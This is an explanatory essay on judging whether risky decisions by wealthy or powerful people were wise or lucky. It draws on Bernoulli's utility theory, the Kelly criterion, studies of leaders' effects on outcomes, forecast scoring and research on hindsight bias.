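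Early mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payout, whoever held it. Daniel Bernoulli disagreed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its average payout is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, but that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

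His explanation is that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. An extra ducat means half as much to someone with 2,000 ducats as to someone with 1,000. Adding up small gains under this rule makes the value of wealth logarithmic, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $1m to $2m or from $1bn to $2bn. To value a gamble, a judge works out the person's total wealth after each possible result, takes the logarithms, and averages them, weighted by probability. For a man with 100 ducats, the lottery ticket is worth the same as a certain gain of 1,318 ducats.

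Bernoulli then considers a merchant in St Petersburg who has bought goods in Amsterdam and could sell them at home for 10,000 rubles. Five in every hundred ships sink on the voyage, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is 500 rubles, so the merchant thinks the price outrageous. But Bernoulli calculates that he should insure the cargo if his other wealth is less than 5,043 rubles, and should run the risk if he has more. The insurer should offer the policy only if he has at least 14,243 rubles. A merchant with 3,000 rubles and an insurer with 50,000 would both be right to sign. The merchant's wealth therefore determines whether buying insurance was wise, even if the ship arrives safely and someone who judges by the result may say that he wasted 800 rubles.

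Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas accepted this rule for people weighing their own prospects, but thought the case was different when a judge had to value those prospects fairly. He had a point about dividing property. If a rich heir and a poor heir inherit the lottery ticket together, a court should not let the rich heir buy the other's share at a low price just because poor people value risky tickets less. But a court judging whether the poor heir was foolish to sell a ticket for 9,000 ducats has to consider how poor the heir was.

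Bernoulli also counted earning power as wealth. He says a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty to give up begging for good. This matters in judging founders, who often seem to have staked everything. Fortune (2017) points out that if Facebook had collapsed, Mark Zuckerberg could have gone back to Harvard and found a great job, and that Jeff Bezos could probably have returned to a well-paid job on Wall Street. Someone with no degree and no savings would have risked much more by starting the same company.

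### The same bet with $300bn and with $20bn

The long shot, with its 20% chance of turning $10bn into $80bn, has the same expected value for anyone who takes it, but Bernoulli's rule gives different answers for different people. The change in the average logarithm of wealth is:

- for someone with $300bn: 0.2 × ln(370 ÷ 300) + 0.8 × ln(290 ÷ 300) ≈ +0.015
- for someone with $20bn: 0.2 × ln(90 ÷ 20) + 0.8 × ln(10 ÷ 20) ≈ −0.25

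The bet is equivalent to a certain gain of about $4.5bn for the first person and a certain loss of about $4.5bn for the second. Someone with a fortune of about $52bn would be indifferent between taking the bet and declining it.

That last figure depends heavily on the logarithm, which *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes as more tolerant of risk than most people are. According to Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), the economist Paul Samuelson seemed to think that a more cautious rule, which values wealth at minus one divided by the amount, fits the data better. Under that rule, the break-even point rises to about $117bn. The bet is worth taking under both rules for someone with $300bn, and under neither for someone with $20bn. For someone with $80bn, the answer depends on the rule, so a judge should hesitate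 to call that person either prudent or reckless.

### How much of a fortune to stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) arrived at the same logarithm without assuming anything about how people value money. He imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes, although the wire is sometimes wrong. If the gambler stakes everything on each game, he maximizes the average of his possible fortunes but will almost certainly go broke. Kelly showed that the gambler's fortune grows fastest in the long run if he stakes a certain fixed fraction of it on each game.

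For a simple bet, this Kelly fraction is the edge divided by the odds. Each dollar staked on the long shot returns $1.60 on average, so the edge is 0.6. A win pays a profit of $7 per dollar, so the fraction is:

0.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6% of wealth

A $10bn stake is 3.3% of a $300bn fortune but half of a $20bn one. Suppose someone with $20bn could choose how much to stake on each of ten such bets in a row, and staked half of their remaining money each time. Their expected final fortune would be about $276bn. But the most likely number of wins is two, which would leave them with $1.6bn, and the chance of ending with more than $20bn is 12%. If they instead staked 8.6% of their remaining money each time, two wins would turn the $20bn into $25bn.

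Even a very good bet can be too big. In a letter quoted by Fox Business, Bezos recommended taking a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff "every time". The Kelly fraction for that bet, which is the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth, is only 9.1%. Someone who staked half their fortune on each such bet would become poorer in the long run.

Kelly's result holds only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings and choose the size of each stake. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, Kelly says, he should choose the bet with the highest expected value. A company often cannot choose the size of its stake, because half a factory may be useless. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler minds being broke.

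The gambler also has to know the odds to calculate the fraction correctly. If the long shot's real chance of success is 15%, the bet still gains $2bn on average, but the Kelly fraction falls to 2.9%. A gambler who kept staking 8.6% would lose money in the long run. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, warn that such errors can lead to over-betting and ruin, and many investors who use Kelly's method stake only part of what it recommends.

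The full Kelly stake is risky even when the investor has estimated the odds correctly. Ziemba describes a simulation with 1,000 runs of 700 bets, each bet returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. The full stake multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but the investor failed to make a profit in 130, and the worst run turned $1,000 into $18. Halving the stakes cut the number of runs without a profit to 46, but only one run grew the money a hundredfold.

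### What one triumph shows about someone who can afford ten bets

Wealth also buys more attempts. If a person with $300bn takes ten independent long shots, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A person with $20bn could afford only two projects, with a 36% chance that at least one would succeed. The public is therefore far more likely to hear of a success by the richer person, even if both people are equally good at choosing projects.

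A success is weaker evidence of good judgment when the person is wealthy enough to make many bets. Suppose an outsider thinks someone is equally likely to be an expert, whose long shots succeed 20% of the time, or an optimist, whose long shots succeed 5% of the time. If the person makes one bet and it succeeds, the probability that they are an expert rises from 50% to 80%. But an optimist who makes ten bets has a 40% chance of at least one success, so learning only that someone with ten bets has had a success raises the probability to just 69%. If the outsider then learns that the other nine failed, the probability falls to 46%, slightly below the original 50%, because an expert would average two successes in ten.

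The bets also have to be independent. If all ten projects rely on the same new battery, they will all fail if it doesn't work, so the chance of at least one success may be little better than 20%. An owner of ten companies may in effect have made only one or two large bets.

Making more bets does not reduce every kind of risk. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering some lunch companions a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 tosses. Samuelson replied that although the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is tiny, the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. He proved that someone who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they could reach during the series should also refuse the series. By the same reasoning, ten long shots are a sensible plan for someone with $300bn mainly because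 each one is sensible at that level of wealth.

Dividing a risk reduces it. Bernoulli considered a man with 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, when one ship in ten sinks. He calculated that the man should value the goods at 6,751 ducats if they travel in one ship, and at 7,033 if he splits them equally between two. Samuelson recommended dividing a risk among more people. The long shot would be reckless for any one investor with $20bn to fund alone, but it is prudent for ten such investors if each puts in $1bn and they share the proceeds, because it then raises each one's average log wealth by about 0.019.

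Large companies can spread their risk across many projects. Bezos wrote in Amazon's *2018 Annual Report* that a company of its size should occasionally have "multibillion-dollar failures", and that one big success can more than pay for many losing bets. Amazon began developing the Fire phone and the Echo speaker around the same time. The phone failed, but customers bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant. Someone who knew about only one of these projects would have misjudged how Amazon chose its bets.

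### Changing the result after the choice

Rich and powerful people can also rescue a decision that has gone wrong. An owner can put in more capital, merge the failing business with a healthy one, or lobby for a subsidy. A head of government can increase a programme's budget or change a law that is holding it back. Both can also influence what the public hears, perhaps by choosing which figures to publish, so a failure may look like a success.

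If a wealthy owner can make half of all failed long shots look successful, an expert will appear to succeed 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and an optimist 52.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5). For an outsider who starts at even odds between the two, an apparent success raises the probability that the owner is an expert to only 53%, compared with 80% when nobody could interfere. The outsider can recover most of the lost information by finding out which projects needed rescuing, what the rescue cost and who paid for it.

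Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, studied 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries between 1997 and 2002 and found that they were significantly more likely to be bailed out than similar companies without connections. Among bailed-out companies, the connected ones performed worse, both at the time of the bailout and afterwards. Connected companies may differ from others in ways the comparison missed, but the pattern suggests that a well-connected company's survival is weak evidence that its managers chose well.

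Someone could reply that being able to repair a bad position is a real advantage, which a sensible decider should count before making the bet. This is right if the decider had good reason to expect it. Suppose a $10bn project has only a 10% chance of paying $80bn, so that it loses $2bn on average. One owner has another business that could use the technology in half of the cases where the project fails. Adapting it would cost a further $5bn and produce something worth $12bn, so for this owner the project is worth:

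−$2bn + 0.9 × 0.5 × ($12bn − $5bn) = +$1.15bn

The same project is a bad choice for an owner without the second business. As with a real option, a plan dated before the failure would be the best evidence that the owner foresaw the repair.

The repair must also create something of value. If the second business pays $12bn for technology worth $2bn, its other shareholders have covered the first project's loss. An outsider should check for this kind of overpayment whenever an owner merges a struggling company into a stronger one, as Elon Musk did after buying Twitter.

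### Who bears the loss

A bet can be prudent for the person who makes it because someone else will pay if it fails. Suppose the owner with $20bn sets up a company to take the long shot, puts in $2bn and borrows the other $8bn. The company promises to repay $10bn, but if the project fails the lenders get nothing and have no claim on the owner's other wealth. The average gains are:

- owner: 0.2 × ($80bn − $10bn) − $2bn = +$12bn
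- lenders: 0.2 × $10bn − $8bn = −$6bn

By Bernoulli's rule, the bet now raises the owner's average log wealth by 0.21, whereas without borrowing it lowered it by 0.25. Lenders who knew the odds would ask for at least $40bn if the bet succeeded. Even on those terms, the bet would raise the owner's average log wealth by 0.13, so borrowing is not the problem in itself. The owner would be at fault for misleading the lenders about the odds, or for borrowing while knowing that they were counting on a government bailout.

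Staff often have less say than lenders. They may lose their jobs if the project fails and get no share of the $80bn if it succeeds, and few can reduce that risk by working for ten employers at once. Anyone judging the decision can ask whether each group agreed to the risk, knew the odds and stood to gain from success. If the answer to all three questions is no, the owner's fortune does not excuse the bet.

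The opposite problem arises when managers bear more of the loss than they should. Low (2020) describes a workshop in which the economist Richard Thaler asked 22 heads of magazines at a large publisher whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of earning the parent company $2m or losing it $1m. Only three said yes, but the chief executive wanted all 22 to accept. If the investments were independent, the 22 together would earn $11m on average, with about a 7% chance of an overall loss. But managers whose single investment failed might lose their reputation or even their job. A board that sees only safe projects from its managers should examine how it treats failure before blaming their judgment.

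### Whether a bet is wise because the decider can afford it

Being able to afford a loss removes only one objection to a bet. The safe-looking bet loses $0.55bn on average. Someone with $300bn could survive that loss hundreds of times, but it is still a bad bet. Under Bernoulli's rule, no one should take a bet that loses money on average, however wealthy they are.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies with plenty of spare cash spend it badly. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, found that cash-rich companies were more likely than others to attempt takeovers, and that these takeovers destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash the buyer held. That figure comes from share prices, which Ben-David and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how takeovers turn out. But Harford also found that operating performance fell abnormally after the mergers.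 Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, found that investors reacted worse to buyers with more cash only when the buyer paid at least partly in shares. They think investors suspected that a company with cash to spare would pay in shares only if it knew they were overpriced, so on their account the cash itself did not cause bad takeovers.

Heads of government can draw on much more money than any company owner, and can spread a loss among many more people. If a $10bn project fails in a country with 50 million taxpayers, the average cost is $200 each. Samuelson's argument for dividing risks therefore seems to make almost any single project affordable. But the harm also depends on which taxes the government raises or which services it cuts, because by Bernoulli's rule, losing $200 hurts someone with $1,000 more than a hundred times as much as someone with $100,000.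 Many losses cannot be divided at all. When a dam fails, the people living below it suffer most of the harm, however many taxpayers paid for it.

A head of government also has fewer chances to make up for a loss. A rich investor can make ten risky investments in ten industries, but a prime minister may face only one decision about going to war. If the country loses that war, a good average result across many wars does not help it.

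A leader's own position can make a bad gamble tempting. Bernoulli admitted that his rule has exceptions. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value the extra money more than a poorer man would. A prime minister who is likely to lose an election is in a similar position. Suppose the chance of re-election is 10% if the prime minister does nothing and 25% after a risky military operation, but the operation does the country more harm than good on average. Ordering it may help the prime minister's career, but it is a bad decision judged by the purpose of the office, even if the treasury could easily pay for it.

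## Telling foresight from luck

A prime minister whose military gamble succeeds will probably claim to have seen what the critics missed, but one who was merely lucky can say the same. The natural check is to look at the leader's other decisions, since an outsider can count their results without knowing what the leader knew each time. Good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over a long enough record, provided it includes the failures. However, few leaders make enough comparable decisions for this to happen.

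### How long a record has to be

Suppose an ordinary executive's acquisitions succeed half the time and a skilled executive's succeed 60% of the time. A board wants a test that an ordinary executive would pass only 5% of the time and a skilled one 80% of the time. The number of acquisitions it needs to see is roughly:

((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Even Cisco's 140 acquisitions would be too few. An executive with only ten acquisitions would need at least nine successes to pass, and a skilled executive would do that about one time in twenty.

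A board that accepts a lower standard of proof can learn something from a shorter record. If it starts at even odds and sees seven successes in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 1.8, so the probability that the executive is skilled rises to 65%. Larger differences in skill also take fewer decisions to detect. The same test needs about 27 long shots to distinguish the expert, who succeeds in 20% of them, from the optimist, who succeeds in 5%. But at $10bn each, they would cost $270bn.

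These figures are for an executive whom the board chose before looking at the record. Among 1,000 ordinary executives with ten acquisitions each, about 11 will succeed at least nine times, and a journalist searching for outstanding records will find them. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* allowed for this effect when it examined 45 years of results from more than 25,000 companies, and it could distinguish the records of fewer than 350 from chance. A company needed at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out.

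Counting successes also treats them all as equally hard. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, show why that can mislead. In one of their examples, skilled and unskilled people are equally common and succeed at first 60% and 40% of the time. An early success brings money and contacts, after which the skilled succeed 70% of the time and the unskilled nearly 60%. After an early failure, the skilled still succeed half the time but the unskilled only 5%. The probability that someone is skilled is then:

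- after two successes: (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.595) ≈ 64%
- after a failure and then a success: (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 87%

The second success is weak evidence because almost anyone with those resources could have achieved it. For the same reason, a second fortune made with the first is weaker evidence of skill than its size suggests. A success after a failure is stronger evidence than two successes only if failure hurts the unskilled far more than the skilled. If the unskilled succeeded 20% of the time after a failure, the 87% figure for a failure followed by a success would fall to just under 63%, slightly below the figure for two successes. Denrell and colleagues found a similar pattern among Canadian ice hockey players who reached the top professional league. Players whom the junior league had initially passed over scored and earned more than those it had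 selected.

### People who call extreme events

Observers often look for someone who predicted one remarkable event instead of checking a forecaster's full record. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a correct prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. Because extreme events are rare, forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to promising signs predict many and so get more of them right.

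Suppose that five of every 100 new products become hits. A careful forecaster predicts two hits and is right about one. A bold forecaster predicts 30 and is right about three. Their errors are:

- careful: 1 false alarm + 4 missed hits = 5
- bold: 27 false alarms + 2 missed hits = 29

The bold forecaster has three times as many hits but almost six times as many errors. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasting awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

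Denrell and Fang tested the argument with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters. In the laboratory, people who made wild predictions that came true were on average the worst predictors. Denrell (2013) says in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that professional forecasters may have reasons to be bold, such as getting on television, but that in the laboratory personality seemed to be enough to make people bold.

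The *Wall Street Journal* had published the professional forecasts, which covered interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly called the most extreme results, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a period of high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

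Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. Forecasters who caught more of the extreme results had larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. A reviewer on the investment blog Daily Speculations thinks some correlation was bound to appear. Someone who often strays far from the average will catch more extremes and miss by more the rest of the time. That is largely Denrell and Fang's point, so it does not refute them, but it means the correlation reflects how often people made extreme forecasts and cannot show that a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign in itself. The reviewer also objects that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. This is a more serious weakness, because one unusual run of inflation could have shaped the ranking.

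Average error is also the wrong way to judge many investors. The expert with the $10bn long shots is wrong four times in five and still makes money, because each success pays eight times the stake. An inflation forecaster gets no such reward for being right about a rare event.

A single success can still be favourable evidence. In the earlier example, one successful long shot raised the probability that a chief executive was the expert from 50% to 80%, but the expert and the optimist took equally many long shots. If the optimist takes five for every one the expert takes, the chance of at least one success is 23% for the optimist and 20% for the expert. An outsider who hears only that the chief executive has had a success should then put the probability that this is the expert at 47%.

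The order in which the outsider learns things matters for the same reason. If the outsider starts with a hit product and asks who predicted it, the bold forecaster is three times as likely as the careful one to have done so. But if the outsider starts with a prediction of a hit and waits for the result, a success instead favours the careful forecaster by 5 to 1, because half of the careful forecaster's predicted hits come true, compared with a tenth of the bold forecaster's.

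In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed the danger of picking out an event first and then judging the forecasts of it. They simulated 10,000 results and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence with an "extremist" who took the same forecasts and always added 2.5 standard deviations. Over all the results, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of results, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

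Courts can make this mistake too. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before an earthquake at L'Aquila that killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. The earthquake alone could not show whether their assessment had been unreasonable, because a scientist who warned of disaster every week would have looked better that day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and averaging the outcomes. For the scientists, that would mean looking at every time experts gave a similar assessment, including when no earthquake followed.

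### Whether it matters who is in charge

Researchers who cannot tell whether one leader was skilled can still test whether leaders in general affect results. If they do, growth or profits should change when a new leader takes over. But countries often replace their leaders because of a bad economy, which may then recover by itself.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of those deaths had nothing to do with the economy. Jones and Olken compared the change in growth after each death with the usual fluctuations in that country. Growth changed more than chance would explain, and they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. They found the effect in autocracies but not in democracies.

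Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, test whether leaders affect results without relying on leaders' deaths. They measure how much of the variation in a result, such as a country's growth, they can account for by who was in charge each year. They then shuffle the order in which the leaders served, keeping the length of each term, and measure again. They repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled order accounts for more of the variation than the real one.

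Suppose leader A governs for two years and leader B for the third. If A is much better than B, growth will be similar in the first two years and different in the third. Reassigning A to the last two years puts a good year and a bad year in the same term, so the leaders' terms explain growth less well. If A and B are equally good, either order is equally likely to explain growth better, even if the economy has its own booms and slumps.

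The shuffling matters because leaders seem to explain a lot even when they have no effect. Real American mayors accounted for 60.8% of the variation in local employment growth, but shuffled mayors accounted for 60.6% on average.

Some of Berry and Fowler's results are:

| Leaders | Result | Estimated share of variation due to leaders | How often shuffled leaders fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
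| Heads of government, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5% |
| Heads of government, lasting democracies | Economic growth | none | 51% |
| US governors | Income | 16% | 24% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 4% |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 43% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | none | 41% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Wins | 21% | 1.5% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Wins | 30% | under 0.1% |

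The estimated shares mean little where shuffled leaders often fit the data better than the real ones, as they did for governors and income. For heads of government, the estimated effect closely matches Jones and Olken's estimate.

The result for chief executives contradicts a large body of research. Berry and Fowler studied nearly 600 American companies and nine measures, including cash flow, investment and profitability. They found a statistically significant effect, at the usual 5% level, only for cash holdings. Even if chief executives had no effect, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. Earlier researchers, including Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar in an influential 2003 study, had attributed much more to individual managers. Berry and Fowler think these researchers credited chief executives with trends that would have occurred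 anyway. Researchers using the usual methods would attribute five good years in a row to the chief executive if the same person was in charge throughout.

A chief executive may still matter even if the test finds no effect. The test reliably detects leaders' effects when they account for 15% of the variation in results, but it often misses those that account for 5%, which could be worth billions to a large company. Berry and Fowler also assume that leaders affect only the years in which they serve, so a successor would get the credit for a research programme that pays off after the executive who started it has left. And if boards choose well, most chief executives will be about equally good. The test would then find no differences between them, even though replacing any of them with a random person would be a disaster.

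The finding that chief executives make no measurable difference on average does not show that any particular decision was luck. Profits combine the effects of thousands of choices by many people. A chief executive who makes one brilliant acquisition and one terrible one may end up with an average record, but someone with the documents could still tell the good decision from the bad one. A strong average effect also does not prove skill in a particular case. Coaches clearly affect results, but they still win some games because an opponent makes a mistake.

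It can take a long time to identify a good leader even in sport, where leaders matter, the aim is clear and everyone plays by the same rules. Bill Belichick coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons in Berry and Fowler's data. They simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and a coach did as well over so long a period in only five of them. Adam Walsh had the best first season in the league's history in 1945, but some coach matched it by luck in 62% of the simulations. Walsh's next season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. From the first four seasons alone, Berry and Fowler could not distinguish any coach in the league's history from a lucky average one. A president's first term also lasts four years, and a president faces far fewer comparable tests than a coach.

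In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to measure how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of about 650 leaders who served at least three years and had complete growth data, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama, the admired first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect, and Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti brought crippling foreign sanctions, had the largest negative one. Autocrats seem to vary more in quality than democratic leaders do, but their countries' growth also fluctuates more, so the good ones are no easier to identify.

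Their findings also suggest how much a voter should discount a leader's growth record. In their simulations, the standard deviation of annual growth is 1.5 points for differences between leaders, 1 point for lasting differences between countries and 5 points for yearly luck. If a voter knows nothing about growth under the country's other leaders, the share of any unusual growth to credit to a leader who has served T years is:

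1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1² + 5² ÷ T)

The best estimate credits a leader with 24% of the difference between the country's growth and its neighbours' after four years in office, and 39% after ten. If a country grows three percentage points a year faster than its neighbours during a leader's four-year term, the leader's estimated contribution is about 0.7 points. Easterly and Pennings's full method, which also uses growth under other leaders, typically shrinks the raw figure by a factor of six. They found that using the unadjusted figure was less accurate than assuming all leaders were equally good.

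Boards do not seem to discount results in this way when they set pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) found that chief executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of profit that came from luck, such as a rise in the world oil price, as for any other dollar, though better-governed companies rewarded luck less. Holmström's case for tying pay partly to the oil price may justify some of this, but it does not explain why better-governed companies would do it less. People may also recognise bad luck in failures more readily than good luck in successes, according to studies reviewed in Liu and De Rond's *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2016).

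### What a buyer knew that others did not

Someone judging a decision with too few results to count can ask how a gain was possible. Jay Barney asked this in 1986 about companies that buy what they need to carry out a strategy, such as a patent, a site or another company. If all the bidders knew what the asset would earn, they would bid its price up to that amount and leave no profit for the winner. A company that pays $8bn in a competitive sale for something worth $12bn therefore either had better information than the seller and the other bidders or was lucky.

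Outsiders can use this argument on the day of the purchase by asking why the seller accepted $8bn and why no rival offered $9bn. A mining company might reply that it owns the neighbouring land and has drilled there. Barney thought companies were more likely to find such an advantage by studying their own skills and assets than by studying the market, which their rivals can study too. "We believed in it more than anyone else did" is a poor answer, because the bidder who most overestimates an asset also tends to win it, and sometimes makes money when the asset unexpectedly rises in value.

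The argument is weaker when there is little competition. A buyer with no rivals and a desperate seller may get a low price through bargaining power, without any special foresight or luck about what the asset will earn.

### Signs of foresight that appear early

The mining company's drilling results would be more convincing if they were in a report written before the sale. Successful people's later explanations are poor evidence, partly because they may sincerely mistake luck for skill. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, people predicted random events. Those whose predictions were more accurate tended to credit their skill and believed they could help others repeat their success.

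Even a dated forecast is useless if no result could count against it. *This one quick trick will allow you to become a star forecaster* (2020) discusses the "40% rule", a trick in which a pundit gives a 40% chance to something improbable. The pundit looks brilliant if it happens, and can otherwise point out that the odds were always against it.

Scoring many forecasts exposes the trick. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave to each possible answer and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 5% chance, the average scores for two forecasts are:

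- 40%: 0.05 × (0.6² + 0.6²) + 0.95 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.34
- 5%: 0.05 × (0.95² + 0.95²) + 0.95 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.095

Forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe, as *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) explains.

Disagreement with the consensus is another early sign of foresight, but an ambiguous one. A chief executive who does what every rival is doing may be right, but success then reveals little about their own judgment. Barney argues that a buyer in a competitive sale can expect a profit only by knowing something the other buyers don't. But Denrell and Fang's overreacting forecasters disagree with the consensus more often than careful ones do. A judge should therefore check how often the person dissents, and whether the person's reasons include evidence that others lacked or had misread. The consensus can also be sensible but wrong. Denrell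 thinks people who expected Elvis Presley or the Beatles to fail were probably using the information they had well.

Past forecasts help when there are few comparable decisions to judge. A leader may make only three or four very large bets, but will make hundreds of smaller predictions about sales, costs, votes and completion dates. A judge can check whether these predictions are calibrated, meaning that things the leader calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Twenty-seven long-shot bets would cost $270bn, but 27 forecasts at 20% cost almost nothing and are just as useful for checking whether things the leader calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time or only 5%.

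The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known work on such records. The Journal of Accountancy's *Beware Expert Predictions* (2006) reports that over 20 years he collected predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*, says the experts did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. They beat undergraduates, but experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. The best forecasters differed from the rest in how they thought. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, Tetlock describes them as sceptical of grand schemes and "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess".

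A famous name or a long career is therefore a poor substitute for a record of scored forecasts. But Tetlock's later work shows that some people have measurable skill. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe a large contest to predict world events. Their team won and beat the simple average of the crowd. It trained its forecasters, gave them reasons to think rigorously, put the best ones in elite teams and improved the formulas for combining their answers.

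Besides being well calibrated, forecasters need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If a third of all bills become law, someone who gives every bill a 33% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which bills are more likely to pass. Skill at predicting events a few months away also may not extend to a bet whose outcome won't be known for 15 years.

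Powerful people seldom publish probabilities, but outsiders can sometimes still score their forecasts. Suppose a chief executive has called 30 launch dates "90% certain" and the company has met 15 of them. If those forecasts had been well calibrated, the company would have met about 27, so the board should not accept the same person's 90% for the next factory. If the dates were really targets meant to hurry the staff, as the chief executive might reply, then investors should not treat them as forecasts.

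Once results start to arrive, a judge can check whether they came about the way the decision-maker predicted. Suppose an investor buys a shipping company, expecting a new canal to bring it more traffic, and the company doubles in value. If the canal opened and traffic rose, the investor's reasoning has some support. But if the canal is still unfinished and a distant war raised freight rates, the investor made money for a reason unrelated to the plan.

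This can change the verdict a good deal. One success raised the odds that a chief executive was the expert to 4 to 1. Suppose that three-quarters of the expert's successes come by the predicted route, compared with a quarter of the optimist's. The probability of an expert is then:

- after a success by the predicted route: odds of 4 × (0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 12 to 1, or 92%
- after a success by another route: odds of 4 × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 1.3 to 1, or 57%

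The same check applies to Sohn's inflation forecast. A judge would want to know whether prices rose because of demand from people who could afford $250 jeans or for some other reason.

Organisations that ignore how a success came about can learn the wrong lesson from it. Liu and De Rond cite research attributing the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to treating lucky near-misses as successes. If a shuttle lands safely after damage its engineers did not expect, the flight has succeeded, but not for the reasons that made them think it was safe.

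How the outcome came about matters for failures as well as successes. If a board paper gave a 40% chance that a rival's patent would block a new drug, and it did, the directors had at least identified the danger. If the drug failed because nobody had checked whether patients could swallow the pill, the same loss would be much stronger evidence of bad judgment.

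## Whether observers can set hindsight aside

Directors who never asked whether patients could swallow a pill will look careless once the drug has failed because patients couldn't. To judge them fairly, an observer who knows that this question was decisive has to work out how obvious it was beforehand. Psychologists have tested for fifty years whether people can do this.

### Fischhoff's experiments

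In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage gave facts that favoured each side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and knew the mountains, and the British officers had learned caution only after several defeats. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

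One group read only the passage. For each of the other four groups, Fischhoff added a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. Students who read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate of their chances from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

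The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.28 when they read no outcome, 5.78 when they read of a British victory, and 4.11 when they read of a Gurkha victory. A historian with the same bias would choose different facts for the story, which would make the ending seem even easier to foresee to readers.

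Some of this might be reasonable, since a British victory is evidence about how such wars usually go. But in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their probabilities for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had read no outcome. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

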